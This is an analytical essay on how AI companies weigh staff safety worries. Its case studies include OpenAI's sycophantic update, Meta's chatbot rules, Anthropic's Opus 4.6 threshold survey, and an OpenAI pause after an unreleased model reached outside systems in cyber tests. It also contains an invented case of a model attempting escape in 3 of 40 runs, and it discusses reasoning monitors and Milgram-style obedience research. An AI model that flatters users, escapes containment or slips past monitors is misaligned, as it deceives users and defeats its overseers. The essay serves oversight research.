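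Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* treats the testers' remarks and the missing test as signs that OpenAI released the update prematurely. The AI newsletter Interconnects is more sympathetic. It notes that weird models are common during development and that it can be very hard to work out what is wrong with one, so relying on qualitative judgement against perhaps hundreds of other signals feels risky. This is a reasonable defence of the people who decided, because very few models would be released if a vague feeling were enough to stop a launch. But OpenAI describes only two options, withholding the update and launching it. It could also have waited a few days while someone tried to find out from the testers what specifically seemed "off".

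OpenAI completed the rollout on a Friday. By Sunday it could see that the model was misbehaving, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It called the launch "the wrong call" and changed its process. Until then, the tests that could block a launch had mostly concerned harm by malicious users, while tests for faults such as hallucination and deception were used mainly to track progress. The company promised to treat bad behaviour by the model itself as a reason to block a launch, even when the only evidence is qualitative and the A/B results look good. It also added tests for sycophancy and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

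The promise to block launches on qualitative evidence is the most important of these, because it gives testers' impressions a formal place in the decision. A test for sycophancy will probably miss the next problem that testers sense. OpenAI did not specify how many testers must be uneasy, or how uneasy they must be, to stop a launch.

### Meta's chatbot rules: approved by everyone

In August 2025 Reuters reported on an internal Meta document of more than 200 pages called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". It set out which chatbot behaviour staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training the company's AI products. As reproduced in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold 'sensual' chats with kids, report shows*, the rules allowed a chatbot to "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". They also allowed it to write an argument that Black people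 are less intelligent than white people, and to produce false stories about real people if it added a disclaimer.

In this case, the document that people were approving described the danger. It lists Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the company's chief ethicist, as approvers. Outsiders had also warned the company about the general risk. Senator Edward Markey wrote in 2023 that chatbots without proper safeguards threatened the safety and privacy of minors, and he wrote again after the Reuters story, urging Meta to keep minors off its chatbots altogether.

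Nobody has published the reasoning behind the approval. The closest thing to an explanation is a caveat in the document that its standards don't necessarily describe "ideal or even preferable" answers, only permitted ones. Evelyn Douek, who studies technology companies' rules on speech at Stanford Law School, distinguished between a platform letting a user post something troubling and the platform producing it, which may help explain the approval. A company with long experience of deciding which posts to tolerate could easily judge its chatbots the same way, asking only what was bad enough to forbid. This is a guess about how the approvers thought, but it fits the caveat.

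Meta confirmed the document was genuine and removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, called them "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and said such conversations should never have been allowed. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters pointed out, and it declined to share the new version. The Decoder later reported that the company had updated its chatbots to block romantic conversations with teenagers, along with conversations about self-harm.

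"Erroneous" is a strange word for these passages. The same document forbade chatbots to describe children under 13 as sexually desirable, so somebody had thought about where to draw a line and drew it in the wrong place. The approvers may have made a different kind of error by signing without reading closely. Three departments and an ethicist reviewed the 200 pages, and each may have assumed that the others were checking the parts outside their own field. If so, having more approvers weakened the review. Thompson would not accept this as an excuse, since a person who approves that many pages of rules about risky content should expect some of the rules to be bad. But the public record names only departments and one job title, so we can't say who in particular should have noticed.

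### Claude Opus 4.6: sixteen members of staff

By February 2026 Anthropic was running out of tests hard enough to show what its models could not do. Its policy at the time included a threshold for models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges that the model had passed most of the automated tests meant to rule out that ability. On one task, making low-level code run faster, it achieved a 427-fold speedup with an experimental set-up. Anthropic estimates that a 300-fold speedup would take a human expert about 40 hours.

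So Anthropic surveyed 16 technical employees on whether Opus 4.6, given better surrounding tools and software, could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven thought this unlikely, three thought it likely, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted the five who had not answered "unlikely", several of whom had given other answers that seemed inconsistent with this one. It concluded that each of them had either had an easier or different threshold in mind or had become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result in the system card as 0 of 16.

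The decision was based mainly on the survey and other qualitative impressions of the model. Specialist teams summarised the evidence, another team criticised the summary, and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) and the chief executive determined that the model had not crossed the threshold. Anthropic described the case for this conclusion as "more tenuous than for any previous model" and expected that models in the near future could well cross the threshold.

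Critics concentrated on the survey. Anthropic had not decided in advance how many employees would have to say yes for it to treat the threshold as crossed, though it said it would expect "many affirmative responses" for a model that had crossed it. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, asks how many would have been enough. He also argues that the survey asked the wrong question, because ruling something out requires showing that it is very unlikely, and employees were only asked whether it was more likely than not. He quotes Peter Barnett of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a non-profit that works on AI risk, who thought the decision went "totally against the spirit" of Anthropic's original policy.

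METR had access to the survey questions and found the same problem in the answer options. According to its *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), which covers the February 2026 report, the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". If all 16 employees had put the chance at 40%, they would all have chosen that answer, and the result would still have been 0 of 16.

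METR also thought the wording might have nudged people towards reassuring answers. Anthropic told them at the top of the form that the survey was a main input to the decision, and the heading above the crucial question described capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". The follow-up could have had a similar effect, because Anthropic contacted only the people whose answers implied more risk. METR saw no sign of strong pressure in those conversations, but it had only Anthropic's summaries of them. Anthropic could easily have removed the doubt by also questioning a few of the eleven people who had said "unlikely", since some of them may have misunderstood the threshold too.

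One of the five never answered the question directly, even after the follow-up. In the summary of its original review, METR (2026) criticises Anthropic for counting this missing answer as a "no". In fact, fifteen people put the chance below 50% and one did not say. METR prepared a second version of the review because it expected Anthropic to correct this.

Earlier surveys had concentrated on the heaviest users of Claude, but this time Anthropic deliberately included people from general research and maintenance roles. Heavy users may overestimate a model because they work on tasks that are easy to automate, while people who have used it less may not know what it can do. METR especially doubted that less frequent users could judge how much more the model could do with better tools. Anthropic recognised the difficulty and said it would like to survey more people.

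Probably none of this led to a bad decision. Mowshowitz thought releasing the model was correct. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from automated research was very low, but it relied on later evidence, including its own tests and months of public use with no credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of science. METR would likely have disagreed if it had only had the evidence in Anthropic's report.

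The consequences of misjudging the threshold were also limited. Crossing it would have required a level of security that Anthropic already had, plus a written case explaining how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own aims. Anthropic was unsure whether the model had crossed the threshold, so it prepared the report anyway and published it a few days after the launch. This was a sensible way to handle a doubtful case, but it would be much harder if the next threshold required something more burdensome, such as months of delay.

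Anthropic also disclosed that its staff, "under time pressure", had used Opus 4.6 to repair the software for testing Opus 4.6 itself. The company didn't think this had distorted the results, but warned that as deadlines stay tight, teams may accept code changes they don't fully understand.

### Tumbler Ridge: whether to call the police

In June 2025 an automated system at OpenAI flagged a ChatGPT user who had described scenes of gun violence over several days, and staff began reviewing the conversations. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, relaying Wall Street Journal reporting, about a dozen employees discussed whether to alert the Canadian police. The company decided not to alert them and banned the account. In February 2026 the user killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, including five children and a teacher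 at a secondary school.

Two press accounts, both drawing on the Journal's reporting, differ about who made the decision. The Standard reports that some employees believed the posts pointed to real violence and urged the company's leaders to contact the authorities, but the leaders refused. Fortune (2026) reports that a dozen staff debated whether to contact the authorities and decided against it. If The Standard's account is right, the employees who objected did what they could inside the company, and the leaders who overruled them owe an explanation. If Fortune's is right, the decision came out of a group discussion, and an outsider would need to know what each participant argued.

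According to The Decoder, a spokesperson said that the conversations did not meet OpenAI's threshold for reporting a user, which is a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others". The company has said that it keeps the threshold narrow because alerting the police more widely could cause unintended harm. This concern is serious, because many people write about violence when they are angry, frightened or working on a novel, and a company that reported all of them would send armed officers to the homes of many who were no danger to anyone. It is also much easier to see which conversation mattered after a shooting than before one.

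But the threshold requires a threat to be both credible and imminent, so the company would not report someone who is clearly planning an attack but is still months away from it. OpenAI had already taken this user seriously enough to ban the account for misuse in "furtherance of violent activities", according to its statement for 1130 NewsRadio's *Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence*. A ban stops one account from using the company's product, but it doesn't alert the user's family, school or local police. The published accounts don't mention any intermediate option, such as consulting an outside specialist in threats of violence.

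OpenAI contacted the police after the attack to offer what it knew. In April 2026 its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote to the town that he was "deeply sorry" the company had not alerted the police earlier. The premier of British Columbia, David Eby, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient", as DW reported.

### August 2026: OpenAI stops a training run

OpenAI also announced, on 18 August 2026, that it had paused its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, in which a model is trained with rewards for doing tasks well. By then the company knew that an unreleased model had reached outside systems during internal cybersecurity tests. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold* (2026), it wanted to strengthen its safeguards before continuing, saying that the risks of developing and testing models internally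 grow as the models become more capable. The article quotes the company's chief scientist and a vice president of research on the new approach but doesn't identify who ordered the pause. OpenAI had not yet set a date for resuming the run.

The pause came after the harm. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues' account of the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI's engineers saw unauthorised traffic about two months before the company understood its significance. Either nobody was responsible for investigating such traffic, or whoever was responsible didn't finish.

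One of OpenAI's new rules deals with this problem directly. The company now monitors its models' reasoning and tool use for signs of trouble. When the system raises an alert, research and safety staff have 30 minutes to establish that it is a false positive, or the run stops. Nobody has to prove first that the flagged activity is dangerous.

The rule depends on monitoring, which OpenAI estimates adds about 20% to the computing power used by the work being monitored. Half an hour is also a short time to investigate something unfamiliar. That should lead to more halts, but it could also lead tired staff to clear alerts too quickly, especially if most alerts turn out to be false alarms. The rule also does nothing about dangers the monitoring misses. Still, it is more specific than a promise to take warnings seriously, because an auditor could check how many alerts came in, who cleared them and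 what reasons they gave.

### From a worry to a number

In three of these cases, the measure was too coarse to capture someone's concern. The expert testers had no score for "slightly off" that they could compare with the A/B results. An Anthropic researcher who thought Opus 4.6 had a 40% chance of replacing a colleague gave the same answer as one who thought it had no chance. The OpenAI employees who feared that a user was violent had to show that the violence was imminent.

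Companies have good reasons for using measures like these. They make it harder for a reviewer to stop a launch out of dislike for a project, and they help different reviewers treat similar cases the same way. A written threshold also stops an executive from inventing a new standard each time. The damage comes when a favourable result ends the discussion and no one goes back to the original worry. A tester who says that a model feels wrong has usually noticed something, even if it turns out to be trivial, and the scores can't show what it was if nobody designed them to measure it.

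In the same three cases, the burden of proof moved to the person who objected. OpenAI could launch its update because users liked it, while the testers would have had to explain their unease well enough to outweigh the users' approval. Employees who wanted to call the police had to meet a high threshold, but no one had to justify doing nothing. Similarly, before the Challenger launch in 1986, managers in effect asked engineers to prove that it was unsafe to fly.

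Anthropic's policy rightly put the burden of proof on the company, which had to rule out that Opus 4.6 had reached the threshold. Any doubt should therefore have counted against Anthropic. But it accepted "less than 50%" as a negative answer and went back only to the employees who disagreed, so the doubters had to justify themselves. This need not have been intentional, since a busy team that expects a negative result will naturally look harder at the answers that don't fit.

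It is also hard to identify who made most of these decisions. Anthropic is the exception, since it says the RSO and the chief executive made the determination. OpenAI uses only "we" in its account of the 2025 update, the Meta document lists departments, and the reports about Tumbler Ridge differ on whether leaders or staff decided. Owing an explanation is one of the five senses of responsibility, and it depends on the decision-maker being identifiable. An apology from a chief executive isn't enough if it leaves out who weighed the evidence and what they were told.

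### Cases that don't fit

As far as the public record shows, nobody objected to Meta's rules, no launch date was pressing, and the people whose job was to block unacceptable rules approved them. This differs from cases where managers overruled an expert, so giving objectors more power would not have helped. It would have been better to make one person responsible for each part of the document, or to show the passages about children to someone outside the company who works on child safety.

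The deadline for launching GPT-4o in 2024 clearly squeezed the safety tests, but nobody has reported that testers found a specific danger and leaders ignored it. The complaint was that the process was too hurried, which can be true even if no harm results. Such complaints are easy to dismiss afterwards because, when a launch goes well, the people who wanted more time seem to have been wrong.

Tumbler Ridge is different again because OpenAI had no product to ship and no obvious commercial reason to keep quiet. Either choice carried risks to other people. In most disputes about a launch, caution means waiting, which mainly costs the company money. But reporting someone to the police can badly hurt that person, so it isn't obvious which choice is the cautious one.

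### How far a handful of public cases can take us

These cases are not a fair sample of safety decisions, so they are a poor basis for estimating how often companies override their testers. The public heard about the 2024 launch because employees talked to a newspaper, about Meta's rules because Reuters obtained the document, and about the police referral because eight people died. Successful objections usually leave much less public evidence. If a tester persuades a manager to delay a model by two weeks, nobody outside the company hears about it. There could be many such cases, and also many bad decisions that did no visible harm and that no one had a reason to leak.

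Openness also distorts the sample. Outsiders can criticise Anthropic's survey in such detail because the company published the original split of answers and let METR see the questions. OpenAI volunteered that its testers had been uneasy about the 2025 update. A company that published only "we tested the model and judged it safe" would have given critics nothing specific to examine, and might look better. A more useful record would list every objection staff raised before a launch, including those that stopped or delayed it, along with who made the decision and the reason they gave.

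## How does a moral question turn into one of obedience or loyalty?

An employee who thinks a model could hurt people may raise a moral question, whether it is right to go ahead, and get an answer about something else, such as whether everyone followed the rules or whether the employee trusts their colleagues. Psychologists and sociologists have studied this shift for more than sixty years, and many of them build on or dispute the obedience experiments that Stanley Milgram began at Yale University in 1961.

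### What Milgram's participants did

*Behavioral Study of Obedience* (Milgram, 1963) describes an experiment in which 40 men from the New Haven area came to Yale for what they thought was a study of memory. They included postal clerks, teachers, engineers and labourers. A rigged draw made each man the "teacher", and he watched the experimenter strap the "learner", an accomplice, into a chair in the next room. The teacher then tested the learner on pairs of words. For each wrong answer he had to press a switch to give the learner an electric shock, which was fake. The switches started at 15 volts and rose in steps of 15 to 450, which was beyond those marked "Danger: Severe Shock".

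At 300 volts the learner pounded on the wall, and after 315 he fell silent. If the teacher hesitated, the experimenter worked through four prompts, from "Please continue" to "You have no other choice, you must go on". The experimenter made no threats, and the teachers kept their $4.50 payment whatever they did. Twenty-six of the 40 teachers continued to 450 volts. Fourteen psychology students who read a description of the set-up had predicted, on average, that about 1% would.

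Cruelty doesn't explain this. When Milgram let 40 other people choose the level of shock themselves, the average was under 60 volts. He also ran many variations on the experiment, and those in his book *Obedience to Authority* show how much the result depends on the situation:

| Situation | Participants who went to 450 volts |
|---|---|
| New baseline: the learner mentions a heart condition and demands to stop | 26 of 40 |
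| The experimenter leaves and gives his orders by telephone | 9 of 40 |
| Two fellow teachers refuse to continue | 4 of 40 |
| Two experimenters disagree about whether to go on | 0 of 20 |
| The participant runs the word test while someone else gives the shocks | 37 of 40 |

When the experimenter gave orders by telephone, several participants gave weaker shocks than he had ordered and told him they were following instructions. This spared the learner and avoided a quarrel. But in a company, an engineer who quietly works around an order leaves managers believing everyone agrees with it.

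The two teachers who refused were actors. One stopped at 150 volts and the other at 210, and both stayed in the room. Most of the participants who then refused denied that the actors had influenced their decision, though one admitted that he hadn't thought of stopping until the actors did.

18 of the 20 participants stopped as soon as the two experimenters disagreed, and none used the order to continue as an excuse to carry on. Some tried to work out which experimenter was in charge. Anthropic's rule that the CEO and the Responsible Scaling Officer must decide together could have a similar effect if staff knew that the two disagreed, although staff might conclude that the CEO outranks the officer.

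The condition in the last row of the table is the closest to office work. Most people who contribute to a release prepare data, write a report or keep the servers going, which is similar to running the word test. Participants in this position told Milgram that the man who pressed the switch was responsible. People at an AI company are also usually further from anyone they might harm than Milgram's participants were. According to Scientific American, almost every participant went to 450 volts in a pilot version where the learner gave no feedback, but only 40% did when they sat in the same room and watched him.

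### The agentic state

Milgram attributed these results to what he called the agentic state, in which a person sees himself as an agent carrying out someone else's wishes. The opposite is autonomy, in which he sees himself as acting on his own. Milgram thought someone who enters a hierarchy tends to shift from autonomy into the agentic state and can't easily shift back.

In *The Perils of Obedience* (Harper's Magazine, 1973), Stanley Milgram wrote that a person who obeys an authority still has a conscience, but his morality "acquires a radically different focus". He feels pride or shame about how well he has done what the authority asked. Loyalty, duty and discipline, the words for this kind of morality, describe how well a person fills a role, whatever the role involves, so an employee can be loyal to a company that is doing something terrible.

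One participant, whom Milgram calls Fred Prozi, shows this change. At 180 volts he protested that he was not going to kill the man in the next room, then asked who would take responsibility if something happened. The experimenter said that he would. Prozi said "All right" and read out the next question. He had raised a moral objection, received an administrative answer and accepted it. He later asked again, got the same answer, and continued to 450 volts. Another participant, Gretchen Brandt, also said she didn't want to be responsible for hurting the learner, but she refused to go on at 210 volts.

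Milgram also thought the gradual increase made it hard to stop. Someone who refuses to give 210 volts has to wonder why he gave 195, and carrying on lets him avoid the question. AI companies often release models in small steps too. A reviewer who accepted a weak argument for the last model may find it awkward to reject the same argument for the next one.

Milgram's own data contain some evidence against the agentic state. After the experiment, participants divided responsibility for the learner's suffering between the learner, the experimenter and themselves. *Becoming a teacher can reduce obedience compared to being solely an examiner* (Grzyb and Dolinski, 2025) reports that fully obedient participants assigned only slightly more responsibility to the experimenter than to themselves. If they had stopped feeling responsible, the gap should have been larger. Grzyb and Dolinski, who defend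 Milgram's theory, reply that people may feel responsible afterwards without having felt it at the time. This is plausible, but nobody measured how participants felt while pressing the switches.

### How organisations change the question

Milgram's participants spent about an hour in a laboratory where one man gave the orders. Scholars who studied armies and companies have tried to explain how whole organisations produce the same effect over years.

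In *Crimes of Obedience* (1989), Herbert Kelman and V. Lee Hamilton start from the My Lai massacre of 1968, in which American soldiers killed hundreds of Vietnamese civilians, and describe three processes. The first is **authorisation**, in which someone with legitimate authority orders or permits an act, and subordinates conclude that they no longer have to make a moral choice about it. **Routinisation** then breaks the act into familiar steps, so that nobody reaches a point where they would naturally raise a moral question. Finally, through **dehumanisation**, subordinates stop seeing the victims as people to whom they owe anything.

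Authorisation and routinisation are easy to recognise in a company with committees and forms. Dehumanisation fits much less well, since AI companies generally don't despise their users. Distance may have some of the same effects, because a future victim of a cyberattack appears only as a number in a risk estimate.

In *Modernity and the Holocaust* (1989), the sociologist Zygmunt Bauman argued that when an organisation divides work finely, each person's moral responsibility for the outcome gives way to technical responsibility for the task. An evaluator with only technical responsibility asks whether her test is accurate, well documented and on time. She should care about these things, but she could do excellent work by that standard without ever asking what the company will do with the result.

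The sociologist Robert Jackall interviewed managers at large American companies in the early 1980s. In *Moral Mazes* (1988), he reports that bosses set general goals and left subordinates to work out how to meet them. The boss took the credit for success, while blame for failure tended to fall on whoever had handled the details. Bosses also had a reason not to ask about those details, since a manager who doesn't know them has no guilty knowledge. One former executive told Jackall that what is right in a corporation is whatever the person above you wants. A manager with a boss like this may write "minor network anomalies" on a form because he has learned how little his superiors want to know, rather than out of carelessness.

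Ann Tenbrunsel and David Messick, who study business ethics and social psychology, argue in *Ethical Fading* (2004) that people deceive themselves until they no longer see the ethical side of a decision, only what looks like a business or technical choice. Euphemisms make this easier, as does moving in small steps. In an earlier experiment, they asked participants to play managers in an industry that had agreed to cut its toxic emissions. Participants who faced a small penalty for breaking the agreement kept to it less than those who faced none, and were more likely to see the decision as a business matter. This was only role-play, but executives might likewise come to treat the fines under California's SB 53 as a price for breaking the law, since they are tiny for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

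These accounts call for different remedies. Jackall's managers often saw the moral problem and knew that raising it could hurt their careers. People like them need protection from retaliation. Someone whose sense of the problem has faded has nothing to report, so they need to be asked the moral question again in plain words, by a colleague or as part of a procedure.

In her 1964 lecture *Personal Responsibility Under Dictatorship*, the philosopher Hannah Arendt argued that "obedience" is the wrong word for what adults do in organisations, because only children obey. She thought an adult who says he obeyed an organisation in fact supported it, and that its leaders would be helpless if enough people withdrew their support. She wanted to ask such people "Why did you support?" instead of "Why did you obey?" On this view, an engineer who says she only followed the process has to explain why she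 thought the process deserved her support.

Arendt probably goes too far if she means that all support is equally voluntary. An employee whose visa depends on the job has fewer real options than one with three offers from rival companies. But Thompson would still hold both responsible for choosing among the options they had.

### Do people obey, or do they believe?

In *Contesting the "Nature" of Conformity* (2012), the psychologists Haslam and Reicher also reject the idea that people blindly follow orders. They argue that Milgram's participants continued because they identified with the experimenter and the science he represented. The participants knew they were doing something unpleasant but thought it served a good cause. This theory is called engaged followership.

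Only the last of the experimenter's four prompts, "You have no other choice, you must go on", is a direct order. Birney, Haslam and Reicher point out in *Obedience to Authority*, an encyclopedia entry, that no participant in the baseline condition continued after hearing it. People were more willing to continue when told that the experiment required it than when given an order, which is difficult for a theory of obedience to explain.

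One obvious problem with this argument is that the experimenter gave the order only after the other three prompts had failed, so everyone who heard it was already close to quitting. Grzyb and Dolinski add that the order contradicted an earlier promise that participants could leave. Haslam, Reicher and Birney avoided the first problem by giving different prompts to different people in an online experiment, and the direct order was still the least effective. But participants only had to choose insulting words for groups of people in photographs.

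In *Engaged followership and toxic science*, Birney, Reicher and colleagues (2022) used the same task to test whether belief in the cause matters. The 30 photographs began with the Ku Klux Klan and ended with a family walking in a park, so the task got nastier as it went on. Among 198 postgraduates, those who thought they were helping neuroscience completed 22.8 photographs on average, compared with 18.1 for those who thought they were helping social science, which people tend to regard as less scientific. A second experiment also found a difference, but a third, in late 2020, didn't. The researchers suggest that the pandemic had raised the standing of social science, which may be true, but they came up with this explanation after seeing the result.

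Researchers also disagree about what Milgram's variations show. He moved one to a shabby office in Bridgeport, with no visible connection to Yale. There, 48% of participants gave the maximum shock, compared with 65% at the university. Birney and colleagues treat this as a dramatic drop, as their theory predicts. Milgram said the difference was not statistically significant, and with about 40 people in each group, it could well be due to chance.

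Haslam and Reicher also asked people to read descriptions of the variations and estimate how strongly each would make a participant identify with the experimenter or the learner. The estimates tracked obedience closely. But Milgram never measured identification, and Haslam, Reicher and Millard acknowledge in *Shock Treatment* (2015) that estimates made decades later are weak evidence. According to Grzyb and Dolinski, raters expected participants in the best-known variation to identify more with the learner, yet most participants obeyed the experimenter. Grzyb and Dolinski also cite a study in which people obeyed just as much when they thought they were helping with a commercial marketing test.

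Recordings in Milgram's archive show that the experimenter often went beyond his four prompts and argued with people who wanted to stop, so some participants faced more pressure than the published method suggests. The writer Gina Perry, who studied the archive, has argued that many participants suspected the shocks were fake and that those who believed they were real were more likely to refuse. If she is right, the 65% figure is too high an estimate of how many people would knowingly hurt a stranger.

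The interviews from just after the sessions don't clearly favour either theory. In Hollander and Turowetz's analysis of 46 interviews with people who had obeyed, cited by Birney and colleagues, 11 people spontaneously mentioned the importance of the experiment. This gives some support to engaged followership, but more people explained that the learner wasn't really being harmed, as they had trusted the experimenter to know what was dangerous.

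The original result was not unique to the early 1960s either. Jerry Burger repeated the experiment in 2009 but stopped everyone at 150 volts for ethical reasons. About 70% were prepared to go further, according to Info Nexus' *The Milgram Obedience Experiment*. This figure is not directly comparable to Milgram's 65%, which was the share who reached 450 volts. In some sessions, Burger also had an actor refuse early, but this made little difference, which suggests that a single dissenter may not be enough to free others to refuse.

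Across all of Milgram's variations, the average rate of full obedience was about 43%, according to a 2014 meta-analysis cited in FORRT's *Obedience to Authority*, so any good theory has to explain the refusals as well. Grzyb and Dolinski discuss another possible explanation, that people obeyed because they dreaded a confrontation. An average of 11% of participants went to the end in the variations where they could stop without openly defying the experimenter, compared with 55% where stopping required a clash. This explanation doesn't require a special mental state or a belief in science, and it suggests a simple improvement companies could make, which is to let people object in writing, before the meeting, to someone other than their boss.

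### What the theories predict for a company with a mission

Suppose a safety researcher joined an AI company because she thinks careful people should build dangerous technology before careless people do. The company now wants to release a model that worries her.

If Milgram was right, an employee's place in the hierarchy matters more than her beliefs. She will defer to a legitimate boss, and she will feel responsible for doing her part well but not for the release. A colleague who joined only for the salary would behave much the same. Both would find it easier to refuse if senior people openly disagreed or if several colleagues refused first.

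According to the engaged followership theory, she goes along because of her beliefs. She would resent a bare order, but she might work all weekend if a manager explained that the release would keep the company ahead of rivals who care less about safety. She would also accept responsibility for her work, and perhaps be proud of it. "The mission requires that we ship" closely resembles "The experiment requires that you continue". That appeal would probably have less effect on the colleague who came for the salary.

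Anthropic's leaders make an argument of this kind against pausing on their own. They may be right, and motivating people doesn't make an argument weaker. But people who joined a company because the argument convinced them probably won't be the ones who test it hardest.

Belief in a mission can also make people resist. Haslam and Reicher assigned men to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison, and the prisoners successfully challenged the guards once they identified with one another as a group. Grzyb and Dolinski complain that the theory of engaged followership does not distinguish identifying with science from identifying with the experimenter. The distinction matters in a company because someone can believe in the mission and think the chief executive has abandoned it. The theory could then explain both the most willing employees and the most determined objectors, which makes it hard to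 refute unless researchers measure beforehand what each person identifies with.

*Engaged followership and organisational misconduct* (Neville, 2023) extends the theory to wrongdoing in organisations, but nobody appears to have published an obedience experiment from inside an AI company. Even a survey would help. Before a launch, researchers could ask staff how strongly they identify with the mission and, separately, with the leadership, then record who objects to the launch and why.

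### One worry and five questions

Suppose the evaluator at the invented company again reports 3 escape attempts in 40 test runs, but this time nobody shortens her report or leaves it unopened.

She is trying to work out whether the model is safe. She can't tell why it tried to get out, so she wants two weeks to investigate. Her manager has to record whether the model passed the test. Under company policy, it passes if it tries to get out in fewer than 10% of runs. It tried in three of 40 runs, or 7.5%, so he writes "passed" and attaches the full report.

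The advisory committee checks whether the staff followed the process. The staff tested the right version of the model, did the required number of runs and submitted the report on time, so the committee recommends release. The executive checks that the right people made the decision, then signs. At a staff meeting the next day, the evaluator asks whether anyone found out why the model tried to reach the internet. The executive replies that some very good people looked at it, and asks whether the evaluator trusts the team.

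| Who has to answer | The question | What would make the answer "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluator | Is it safe? | A plausible way for the model to cause harm |
| Manager | Did it pass the test? | One more bad run |
| Committee | Was the process followed? | A late report or the wrong version of the model |
| Executive | Did the right people decide? | A missing signature |
| Evaluator again | Do you trust the team? | Her willingness to insult her colleagues in public |

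The manager, the committee and the executive all gave true answers, but nobody found out why the model did it. "Passed" was also less reassuring than it looked, because 3 failures in 40 runs are consistent with a true failure rate anywhere from about 2% to 20%.

Bauman's idea of technical responsibility fits the manager, and Kelman and Hamilton's account of routine fits the committee. The authorisation is circular. Committee members feel free to recommend release because the executive will make the real decision, and the executive feels free to sign because the experts have recommended it.

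The question about trust is the most troubling because it is about the evaluator, not the model. She could trust all her colleagues and still think they are wrong. The honest reply would be "Yes, and why did the model do that?", but few people would say this to an executive in front of the whole company.

A better summary might have prevented the harm in the original case, but here everyone received the full report, so the company needs a different remedy. It could put the evaluator's question at the top of every form, with a space for the answer and the name of whoever gives it. An executive who has to write "We don't know why the model did this, and I am approving it because..." may still approve it, but she can no longer do so just by checking that others have signed.

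### "Disagree and commit"

Companies often answer moral complaints by talking about procedure. Meta's spokesman objected to the chatbot rules about children partly because they broke company policy, though that was surely not the main problem with them. OpenAI's spokesperson answered complaints about the hurried, week-long testing of GPT-4o by defending the process, which didn't settle whether a week was enough.

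"Disagree and commit", a phrase long popular in American technology companies, asks people to object. Amazon's leadership principles require leaders to challenge decisions they disagree with, even when this is uncomfortable, and then to "commit wholly" once someone has decided. In his 2016 letter to shareholders, Jeff Bezos, Amazon's founder, gave an example in which he deferred to his staff. He doubted a television series was worth making, but his team disagreed, so he told them that he would disagree and commit.

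It seems an excellent rule for choosing television series. Teams that reopen every argument get little done, and people who have had their say usually work better than people who haven't. Bezos also wrote in the letter that many decisions are reversible and don't need a heavy process. If the series had failed, Amazon could have cancelled it and would have borne most of the cost itself.

Some safety decisions are hard to reverse. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained system), other people will keep their copies. The people who would suffer from a bad decision may also have had no part in the discussion, and they haven't committed to anything.

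A company can reasonably expect an engineer who lost an argument to "commit" in the sense of doing her work properly and not sabotaging the launch. It would be wrong to also expect her to tell the board that she agrees, remove her objection from the record or stop looking for evidence that she was right. That would turn a disagreement about a model into a test of loyalty.

### When it is reasonable to defer

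It is often right to defer to a decision one disagrees with. An evaluator sees one set of tests, while a committee may have seen twenty. Her colleagues also have consciences, and if she overrides a fair decision, she is treating her own judgement as worth more than theirs.

Giving more people an individual veto also raises the chance that a false alarm will stop a release. Suppose 20 people test a safe model and each has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm. If any one of them can stop the release, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 64% chance that someone will stop it.

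A person's conscience is never fully independent of authority. First Things' *Authority and the pretence of autonomy* makes this objection to Milgram, who himself described how children learn their morals from parents and schools that also teach them to obey. An engineer's sense of what is dangerous comes partly from her training and her colleagues. When she defers to people who know more about biological weapons than she does, she still uses her own judgement, because she has to decide whom to believe.

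Deference becomes evasion when people use it to avoid their own responsibilities. Before deferring, the evaluator has to tell the decision-makers what she knows, including anything that doesn't fit on the form. She should then find out whether anyone has answered her question. Even an excellent committee's approval doesn't answer it, whereas "The model was following a broken link in its instructions, and we have fixed it" is an answer she can check.

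She should also look at how the process has worked before. If a committee has approved every model it has reviewed, it may have seen only good models, but its approval gives her little information about this one. Whether leaders accept decisions that go against them also matters. If OpenAI's leaders bypassed the Safety Advisory Group to speed up launches, they would have a weak case for asking staff who wanted to slow one down to defer.

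Her reasons for deferring can also stop applying. If the model tries to reach the internet again a week after release, she knows something the committee didn't know when it gave its approval, and she has to raise the question again. How much further she should go depends on how bad the harm could be and whether the company could still undo it.

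## Does handing a decision to another person or to an AI system change how people act?

Milgram's participants took orders, but economists have studied people who can make a decision themselves or hand it to someone else. They usually use the dictator game, in which one player divides a sum of money and the others have to accept the result. Because that player alone is responsible for the split, experimenters can add a go-between and see whether the player becomes more selfish and whether the others mind a selfish split less.

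People generally act differently when they hand a decision to another person or to an AI system. Recent experiments suggest that people cheat more when they hand a task to a machine, although this depends heavily on how they instruct it.

### Paying someone else to be selfish

Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which one player repeatedly either shared money with a recipient or hired an agent to decide how much to share. Recipients got significantly less when agents decided, in many cases close to nothing. The usual explanation is that the player and the agent both feel less responsible, the player because he hasn't made the selfish choice himself and the agent because he feels he is only carrying out orders.

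Repeated hiring may matter too, because an agent who wants to be hired again has a reason to be stingy even if nobody asks him to be. Similarly, if OpenAI's leaders kept reappointing the members of its Safety Advisory Group who raised the fewest objections, the group would become more lenient without anyone asking it to. There is no public evidence that this has happened, but it would be hard to see from outside.

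### Where the blame goes

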